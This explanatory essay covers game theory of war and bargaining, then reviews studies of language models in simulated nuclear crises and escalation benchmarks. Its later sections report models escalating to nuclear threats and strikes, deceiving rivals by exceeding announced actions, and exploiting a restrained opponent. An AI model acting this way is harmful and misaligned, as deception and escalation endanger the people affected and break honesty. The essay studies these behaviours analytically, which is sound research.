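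Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of model and objected that once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would like to offer more, but can't under the rules of the game. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A can't have an unlimited right to reopen talks. If B could never fight while A wanted to keep talking, A would have no reason to concede anything, and B would be stuck with terms worse than war. They also show that if B could have three levels of strength, then after one refusal A might still be too hopeful to make an offer that the strongest B would accept. Their answer is convincing for any contest in which one side can attack while the other still wants to talk, which includes most wars.

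Thinking about what a rival's choice reveals can even start a war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), either side can attack, and each gets half of a prize worth 1 if neither does. A third of states have a hidden weakness, and the rest are sound. A sound state beats a weak one 65 per cent of the time, and all other wars have even odds. A sound state that doesn't know its rival's type therefore has a 55 per cent chance of winning. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, that state expects 0.45 from fighting, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace.

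However, a sound state may reason that its decision matters only if the rival isn't going to attack anyway. If sound states attack and weak ones don't, a rival that holds back must be weak. Against a weak rival, war is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so the sound state attacks. Every sound state reasons this way, so war breaks out between eight pairs in nine, even though every state started out pessimistic about war. The model also has a stable outcome in which nobody attacks. The states can't tell which outcome they are in just by reasoning well, so their expectations of each other matter as much as their intelligence.

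### Learning during a war

Fighting can correct a mistaken estimate. If A and B in the final-offer example fought a skirmish with the same odds as a war, A would learn as much from the result as from a spy who is right 70 per cent of the time. Much like animals in the sequential assessment game, states might therefore fight skirmishes to avoid a larger war.

Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) models war as a costly process in which states can keep making offers but risk military collapse. They may be unsure about the cost of fighting or the distribution of power. The difference matters because states learn something about an opponent's strength from a battle, but much less about how much that opponent is willing to lose. Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) uses a similar model and finds that states learn more from offers and refusals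 than from the battlefield.

If both sides are fully rational, this learning should be quick. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that they can update their beliefs from each other's bargaining, which pushes them towards a rapid settlement. Greater capability might therefore shorten the wars it doesn't prevent. But Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, found that when the private information is about military strength, wars can last quite a long time even if the two sides can exchange offers frequently. In their model, the chance that a continuing war ends in a negotiated settlement first falls and then rises.

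Powell came to think that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars. The two sides should learn a good deal about each other as they fight, so something else must be keeping them from settling.

### A rival that is growing stronger

Suppose A and B both know everything, but A is about to become much stronger. The territory is worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the territory from then on.

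If B attacks now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning a territory worth 2, so it expects 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. If B keeps the peace, A can let it have the whole territory in the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B, so B attacks. In Fearon's version the rising state makes all the demands, so B would get nothing in the second period and peace would be worth at most 1.

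A deal that gave B 0.8 in each period would be better than this war for both sides. B would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But in the second period, A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.2. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, where a deal is better than war for both sides but one side would later gain by breaking it.

If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning in the two periods, B attacks whatever A offers when

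p₂ − 2p₁ > a + b.

With the same starting point and costs, peace is still possible if A's chance of winning rises to no more than 0.6. Beyond that, A can't offer enough in the first period to make up for what B will lose in the second. The danger therefore comes from a rapid change in the capability gap. If both states grow stronger at the same rate, their chances of winning don't change and the problem doesn't arise, however capable they become.

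Better judgement and foresight make this problem worse. If B considered only the first period, it would expect 0.7 from war and could get up to 1 from peace, so it could keep the peace. It could also keep the peace if it expected A's chance to rise only to 0.5, because peace could then be worth as much as 1.6. But if B correctly predicts A's growth, it attacks. Fearon points out that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear being attacked.

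The same problem can arise when the prize is itself a source of strength, because even a small concession can be dangerous if it makes a rival more capable. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some small islands that would help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks their fear made them more willing to risk war but doesn't by itself explain why war began. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause this problem are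 extremely rare.

Sudden shifts in power may be less rare among AI agents, whose abilities can jump when a developer replaces the underlying model. A jump in AI capability could also change the balance between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on the losing state seeing the jump coming and still being able to stop it by force. A rising state has a reason to limit its own growth if that would prevent an attack.

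### The advantage of striking first

Two states of equal and constant strength can face a similar problem if the one that attacks first is more likely to win. Suppose each would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 35 per cent if it attacked second, and that fighting a war loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory. Either state can expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from attacking first, so each needs at least 0.55 of the territory to stay at peace. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the whole territory.

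In general, no peaceful split survives if

p_first − p_second > a + b,

where the left-hand side is how much a state improves its chance of winning by striking first instead of second. In the example, this gain is 0.3 and the total cost of war is 0.2. If the gain were only 0.1, each state would need 0.45, and they could divide the territory peacefully.

Fearon compares states that gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate next time. This problem arises only when striking first improves a state's chance of winning. If attacking merely brings smaller losses than defending, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war gets narrower but doesn't disappear.

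Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's point that a first-strike advantage works like a large, rapid shift in power. A state that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its rival. This shift can happen in minutes, leaving little time to talk.

Speed can therefore discourage or encourage fighting, depending on whether it helps the defender or the attacker. Faster weapons make it easier to disable a rival before it responds, which increases the gain from striking first. Faster warning and response reduce that gain. The reconnaissance satellites that Early and Gartzke studied probably did this by making surprise attacks harder.

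Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 thought the advantage was large, yet their countries had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. When the range is narrow, even a small disagreement about strength can prevent a deal.

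*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, 2020) suggests another way speed can cause trouble. It describes a wargame in which people played out a future military crisis between forces with many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve. This was a single exploratory game, run before LLMs could take part in such exercises, and the players had to imagine how the machines would behave, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

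In Fearon's model, war is always a deliberate choice. The RAND game allowed for accidents, and players could use the risk of one to pressure the other side.

### Resolve and the risk of accidents

In a crisis that nuclear strategists call a contest of nerves, neither side wants a nuclear war, but each can take actions that might start one, hoping the other will back down first. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, studied how resolve affects these contests. They measured resolve by how well an actor would do in the escalated war, so it includes some fighting ability as well as willingness to endure harm.

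In their example, a defender can respond to a challenge cautiously, with a 5 per cent risk of war, or boldly, with a 20 per cent risk. If there is no war, the defender gets 0.4 of the prize after a cautious response and 0.75 after a bold one. War is worth −2 to a defender with low resolve and −1 to one with high resolve. The first two rows of the table show the expected payoffs for each type of defender.

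| Contest | Defender's resolve | Cautious response (5% risk) | Bold response (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves | Low | **0.28** | 0.20 |
| Nerves | High | 0.33 | **0.40** |
| Capabilities | Low | −0.085 | **0.04** |
| Capabilities | High | **0.275** | 0.18 |

The defender with high resolve chooses the bold response and accepts four times the risk of war. Kenkel and Schram prove that more resolved actors take greater risks and do better on average in every contest of nerves that fits their definition, whatever the bargaining rules and however much the two sides bluff. If greater capability makes an agent less afraid of all-out war, the agent should therefore escalate further in such a contest.

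The pattern can reverse in what Kenkel and Schram call contests of capabilities, where the responses have direct costs, as a blockade or an airlift does. The last two rows give their example. The bold response costs the defenders with low and high resolve 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, while the cautious response costs them 0.45 and 0.1. War is also less bad for them in this example, at −0.3 and −0.1. The defender with high resolve chooses the cautious response because it is fairly safe and its cost is low. The defender with low resolve gains too little from the cautious response to cover its cost, so it takes the 20 per cent risk.

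The pattern that applies depends on what else the actor can do. Kenkel and Schram suggest that North Korea may be willing to raise the risk of nuclear war but has only a limited ability to fight a conventional war or carry out small, precise operations. An agent that is strong only in the most extreme forms of conflict has less reason to keep a contest limited.

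## Did AI models that read their rivals well hold back in a simulated nuclear crisis?

A side that can tell how much risk its rival will accept also knows how far it can safely escalate. Three language models played against each other in Payne's simulated nuclear crises of February 2026. Each turn, a model had to forecast its rival's next move before choosing its own. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate forecasts but did not hold back. It won every open-ended game against the other models by escalating further than they would.

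### How the game worked

The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 was not Anthropic's latest model even at the time of the games, since Barkan and colleagues had tested Sonnet 4.5 the year before.

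One model led State Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions. The other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Both models chose at the same time from verbal descriptions of the 30 options. Each option also had a score, which the models never saw. The scores ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and a threat to destroy cities 850.

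After each turn, the state with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game by knockout. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

### Reading resolve when strength is visible

Most contest theory is about finding out who is stronger. The models in these games already roughly knew, because every turn they saw each side's conventional and nuclear fighting power. A model leading Alpha might learn, for example, that it had 39 per cent of the total conventional power and 57 per cent of the nuclear power. It had to work out how far its rival would go, based on the rival's announcements and actions over the last five turns and a longer record of times when the rival had gone much further than it had said it would.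 The forecasts therefore test how well a model judged its rival's resolve, but hardly test how well it could judge strength.

| Model | Average error (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | Expected too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | Expected too much aggression |

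Payne presents the average errors as results from open-ended games in his main text, but as results from the whole tournament in his appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it gives a total of about 650 forecasts, and two forecasts in each of the tournament's 329 turns make 658.

The measure is rough. A model that predicted border incursions (50) but faced all-out conventional war (100) would still have been within 50 points. GPT-5.2's average probably overstates its accuracy, because it includes 80 forecasts from its game against itself, a 40-turn standoff in which very little happened. If those forecasts missed by 30 points on average, the rest missed by about 124. Gemini's average may understate its accuracy, because Gemini played mostly under deadlines, when at least one rival behaved very differently from usual. Claude may well have been the best forecaster of the three, but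 the size of its lead depends partly on which games it played.

### Pushing a rival that would not push back

Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. When the level was between 200 and 500 points, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time, and above 500 points it did so 60 per cent of the time. On the fortieth turn of one game, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's cities.

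GPT-5.2 usually announced that it would act with restraint, and then did. Its rivals learned to trust its statements, which made it safe to attack. According to Payne, it held 57 per cent of the nuclear power in its open-ended games, but this didn't help it because its rivals didn't expect it to use the weapons.

Poor judgement was only part of GPT-5.2's problem. On average it expected less aggression than it faced, and it once attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration". But it also recognised that Claude was exploiting its restraint, and it still held back. Payne suspects that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, because raters may have preferred peaceful answers. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI, but if he is right, Claude and GPT-5.2 differed more in what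 they were willing to do than in what they understood.

Claude largely followed Maynard Smith and Parker's stable strategy, escalating against a rival that seemed weaker, in this case in resolve. In their model, such a contest usually ends without harm because the weaker agent also recognizes the imbalance and withdraws. GPT-5.2 neither matched Claude's escalation nor withdrew. If the weaker side won't give way, the stronger side's accurate judgment of its rival can't prevent a fight on its own, and may even lead it to start one.

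It is harder to tell how much Claude gained from deception. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception's potential. But his paper describes the timing of the announcements in two different ways. In one account, a model decides whether to trust its rival's announcement before seeing what the rival does. In the other, the announcement reaches the rival only on the next turn, together with the action it was supposed to disguise. If the second account is correct, an announcement could not mislead a rival about the move it accompanied and could only build a reputation for later turns. That reputation may have helped Claude, since its rivals could see its record and still failed to adjust.

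### Nobody gave way

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of their decisions). Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they consider any concession ruinous to their reputation.

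The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A concession had a negative value, so it widened the gap between the two states' actions and lost territory faster. Giving up early counted as the same loss as fighting to the end and losing, with no credit for the cities or soldiers saved. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, the weaker agent gives way only because it could be injured, so if losing a fight is no worse than leaving, it should never leave, even when badly outmatched.

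The models could still have taken the damage into account, since Payne's code doesn't specify what they should maximise. GPT-5.2 apparently did, and kept trying to limit its strikes to military targets. But the prompts gave the models reasons not to hold back. In one scenario, a leader who backed down would lose one ally after another. In another, the winner would take an entire mining concession, with no partial victory possible.

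The menu also had no option to divide the territory. The closest option was to stop all military activity and propose a ceasefire, which counted as a concession. The models could make public statements but had no way to turn one into an agreement. The tournament therefore tested whether models would give way much more than whether they could make a deal.

Threats rarely made a rival step back. The rival chose a less violent action on the next turn after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes mere signalling. For actions rated 450 or more, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 4 of 28 cases (14 per cent) in another. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers, gives 25 per cent as the rate after the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but neither count supports that. Payne gives no rate for conventional actions, so it isn't clear whether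 nuclear actions made rivals less likely to step back.

Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led to a less violent action 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34. Claude carried out far more of what it threatened, but its threats worked only slightly more often (29 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.2).

### Deadlines and sudden changes of resolve

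The results for GPT-5.2 reversed when the games had deadlines. The table gives the first-named model's wins and then its rival's.

| Pairing | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Claude and Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with deadlines. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed.

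GPT-5.2's rivals didn't predict how far it would escalate. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed a lead of 5 to win by knockout. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted no more than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won by knockout. On the last turn of another game, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

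Payne observes that the models noticed the warning signs but still forecast restraint. Their mistake makes sense, because averaging many readings of a rival, as contestants do in the sequential assessment game, helps only if the rival stays the same. GPT-5.2's willingness to escalate changed during the crisis. Each turn without escalation had made its rivals more confident that it would remain restrained, and that forecast soon proved wrong.

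A rival with more foresight might have considered GPT-5.2's incentives on the last turn. A side that is behind when the game is about to end has so little to lose that almost any gamble is worth taking, like an animal with no future in Enquist and Leimar's model of fatal fighting. GPT-5.2 reasoned much like this on the final turn of the game over mining rights, justifying a nuclear strike on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

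The reversal is striking but rests on few games. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 went from three losses to three wins. If those three wins had fallen at random among the six games, all of them would have landed in the deadline games one time in 20. (One of Payne's notes also credits Claude with a win over GPT-5.2 in a deadline game, which contradicts his results.)

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers, while one deadline scenario had the rival about to launch a nuclear attack and said success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the nuclear attack scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still chose to de-escalate. Those rounds would be the best evidence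 that the deadline itself mattered, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

### When a model met its own copy

Each model played one game against itself, so the two leaders were equally capable even though their states had different forces.

| Model | Scenario | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | A rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
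| Gemini | Competition for minerals, with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | A test of alliances | Turn 6 | 40 turns |

The third column, which Payne labels "turns to nuclear", must count nuclear signalling, although he describes Claude's turn 4 as nuclear use. GPT-5.2's copies have an entry for turn 6, yet they never went above 125, the level at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. In Claude's game, the first clear nuclear attack Payne quotes came on turn 5, when one copy chose a campaign of several tactical strikes. The other copy was then 3.95 points behind. Two turns later, the trailing copy threatened to destroy cities while the leader chose a much weaker nuclear threat, and the trailing copy won by knockout.

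Claude's copies resolved their contest fastest, but they did so by escalating rather than by reaching an agreement. GPT-5.2's copies kept the crisis mild but didn't settle it. One slowly lost ground, but neither gave way, and the game stopped at the turn limit with a difference of 0.48 points.

Payne calls Claude's game a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats, which made both escalate faster. However, he rates GPT-5.2's copies as equally credible, and their game was the longest and mildest of the three. Credibility can explain both outcomes only if it also matters what each side expects the other to do.

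We can't tell from these games how much the choice of model mattered, because the scenarios differed. The alliance scenario allows a fairer comparison. Claude and Gemini reached 850 points in a 16-turn game, Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575 in 19 turns, and two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other stayed at 125 for 40 turns. The choice of model seems to have made a large difference, although each pairing played this scenario only once.

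### A game that rewards climbing

Since territory went to whoever chose the higher action, a model had to go higher than its rival to win, and it could use a good forecast to decide how high. One rule discouraged empty threats. A threat to destroy cities scored only 350 points until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. After that it scored the full 850, more than a campaign of several tactical strikes. Claude's habit of climbing to 850 and stopping there was close to ideal play under this rule. Its success shows that it understood its rivals and the game, but is weak evidence that good judgement makes an agent aggressive where fighting causes real losses.

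The prompts may also have encouraged escalation. Beta's leader had an "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" character, and Alpha's intelligence reports described that leader's appetite for risk as dangerously high. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it may partly have been playing its assigned role. In nick238's Hacker News thread on *Shall we play a game?*, a reader quoted a complaint about a line in the published code stating that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". Another reader pointed out that people given such prompts might also choose nuclear options, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

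Payne anticipated the charge that he had primed the models, and replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in either role, and that identical prompts produced very different behaviour. These results are good evidence that the prompts don't explain the differences between models, but they don't rule out that the prompts made all of them more aggressive. Payne also thinks some resemblance to real history is useful because it lets models draw on what they know.

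Another objection concerns accidents. Once a state chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would raise it by one to three steps. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents never made an action milder and that the totals count them as the models' own behaviour. Two of the tournament's three full nuclear attacks were accidents that raised lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to the highest option. Only Gemini chose that option deliberately. Payne discloses this and treats GPT-5.2's choice of something lower as a sign of real restraint, but elsewhere he describes the model as willing to reach the highest level.

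Accidents also made resolve harder to read. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the affected state knew that its action was unintended. The prompts invited models to consider telling their rivals, but none ever did, and the rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Because accidents only ever made actions more escalatory, they made states look more determined than they were.

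The tournament's best-known figure, 95 per cent, also needs careful reading. Axios reported it as the share of games in which the models used nuclear weapons, while King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to signalling. Payne gives 95 per cent both for games in which the two sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use, which would be 20 of the 21 games in each case. But he counts every action of 450 or more as use, including threats to destroy cities. According to the LessWrong post's interpretation of his results, even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level no more than 11 per cent of the time.

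### Changing the game

The closest thing to a rerun gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran with AI players at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the players could write their own moves. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations, so widening the gap in strength did not make them escalate. In the third version, one side received an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

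An explicit goal of this kind makes the prize more valuable relative to the harm of fighting, which leads to more escalation in most contest models. League and Dawson suspect that the AI models in earlier studies were responding to goals more than to any preference for conflict. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their setup differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free-form moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

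Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text that is full of coercion and nuclear strategy and contains much less about how crises calm down. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could strengthen a model's restraint.

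League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, changing only the goals and the form of the moves. This would help separate the model's effect from the game's. Testing the assessment idea would require a further change, such as showing a model its rival's past moves in some runs and hiding them in others. An experimenter could also compare weaker and stronger versions of a model from the same company. Payne's three models came from three different companies and differed in training and temperament as well as in foresight. Their order in the tournament matched their order in forecasting accuracy, with Claude winning 67 per cent of its games, GPT-5.2 50 per cent and Gemini 33 per cent. With only three models, however, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

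## Do newer or stronger models escalate less in other crisis tests?

Payne's tournament couldn't separate the effect of ability from that of training. Since 2024, other researchers have tested larger sets of models in simulated crises, sometimes including two versions from the same developer. In several of these tests the stronger version escalated less, but the two versions usually differed in other ways too.

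### Weaker and stronger models from one company

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran a game in which eight imaginary countries dealt with each other for 14 days. In each game, one model played all eight countries, so there was no capability gap between them. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. De-escalation scored −2, business as usual 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. Five models, all now obsolete, each played ten games in each of three scenarios.

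Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. The table gives the results for the scenario that began without a conflict.

| Model | Average daily score per country | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

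GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and escalated much less. GPT-3.5's escalation score was about twice as high in this scenario and at least one and a half times as high in the other two, which began with an invasion and a cyberattack. This is some of the best evidence that stronger models are more restrained, but Rivera and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about how it trained either model.

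Results from GPT-4-Base suggest that training matters a great deal. This version of GPT-4 lacks the later training on human feedback but should have had much of the same knowledge. It used nuclear weapons in 7.1 per cent of its actions, while the finished GPT-4 never used them. The base model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." But it was also worse at following instructions, and it didn't see the full history of past actions. A random choice among the 27 actions would land on any particular one 3.7 per cent of the time, so some of its nuclear attacks may have been close to random.

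The ranking also depends on the measure. Llama 2 had the lowest score, but a larger share of its actions than of GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's were violent. The score adds up everything a country does in a day, so GPT-4 could get more than twice Llama 2's score through frequent posturing without attacking anyone.

GPT-3.5 was again the most confrontational model in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The study presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were each given the same crisis separately and simulated the discussions of six-person teams. The experts and models chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let a new AI-enabled weapon operate fully automatically.

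Yet the newer and more capable GPT-4o was no more restrained than GPT-4. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The table shows how often teams that de-escalated on their first move then made an aggressive second one.

| Players | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |

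The order of the models is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, but it shows no steady fall in aggression as models improve. The stronger models didn't behave more like experts either. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. It isn't clear whether this counts against the stronger models, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best response.

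### Randomness that looks like aggression

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They expected it to escalate more quickly than the larger models, but its average escalation score was 6.4, lower than GPT-4's. If the two studies' scores are comparable, one of the weakest models to play the game was also among those that escalated least.

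They then changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average score by 38 per cent, and lowering it almost to zero reduced the score by 48 per cent. The model's knowledge of crises was the same at every setting, so it doesn't explain these reductions.

The scoring may be part of the explanation. A random choice can add up to 60 points but subtract only 2, and a player choosing at random among the six levels of severity would average 17 points per action. An erratic model can therefore look aggressive, and a stronger model that makes fewer erratic choices can look more peaceful, even if both usually prefer the same moves.

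### Benchmarks without an opponent

Researchers can ask models what a country should do in many separate situations instead of running whole games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have built two benchmarks of this kind.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the options were to use force, threaten it or do neither, the smaller version chose force far more often. The paper gives the difference as 26 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points.

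This comparison isolates size fairly well, because the two versions belong to the same family and generation. But size can't explain the differences between companies. Qwen2, with 72 billion parameters, was about as escalatory as the small Llama, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least escalatory models. The available options also affected what models recommended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but mostly recommended threats when they were an option.

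The more recent benchmark covers nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. They then changed the countries and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in all.

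In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

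Newer models weren't consistently milder. ERNIE 4.5 came out in the first half of 2025 and GLM-4.7 at the end of that year. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest, recommended both no escalation (58 per cent of answers) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model. The benchmark includes only one model from each company, so it can't show whether any company's models are becoming more restrained. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presented the results in December, warns against using them to rank models and says the benchmark can't determine why the models differ.

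Randomness also affects these results. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. GLM and DeepSeek escalated the most and were the least consistent. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave at least one non-nuclear answer. A more consistent model isn't always a safer one, though, since Gemini was by far the most consistent.

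A model that knows more about the world could recommend escalation more often when advising North Korea and less often when advising China. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real strategy, because some states rely on nuclear threats more than others, and Kenkel and Schram suggested that North Korea is one of them. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

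A model that avoids escalation isn't always more willing to make agreements. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. These refusals are hard to interpret because the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a few of these questions and reran them, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they offered to cooperate on certain conditions.

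In both benchmarks, nobody responds to what the model recommends, so the model doesn't have to judge a rival's strength or resolve from its behaviour, or adjust to unexpected moves. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether judging a rival better leads to more or less escalation.

### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter held ability constant by giving one model, Mistral-7B, different instructions. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

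| Addition to the prompt | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | – |
| A summary of research on escalation | Not stated | −8% |
| Write private thoughts on balancing goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.6 | −28% |
| Write private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.8 | −57% |

When told to think about de-escalation, the model took over 80 per cent fewer violent actions and no nuclear ones. It could evidently play much more mildly than it did by default. Giving it facts about escalation had much less effect than telling it to look for ways out. These results come from ten games per instruction with one small model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

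Asking models for restraint doesn't always work. In their game, Lamparth and colleagues gave the players three priorities from the president, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire in some circumstances, but they didn't fire at the vessels more often. GPT-3.5 may have given too much weight to the first two priorities. If so, the stronger models were less dangerous because they understood the instructions better. Differences in training could also explain the results.

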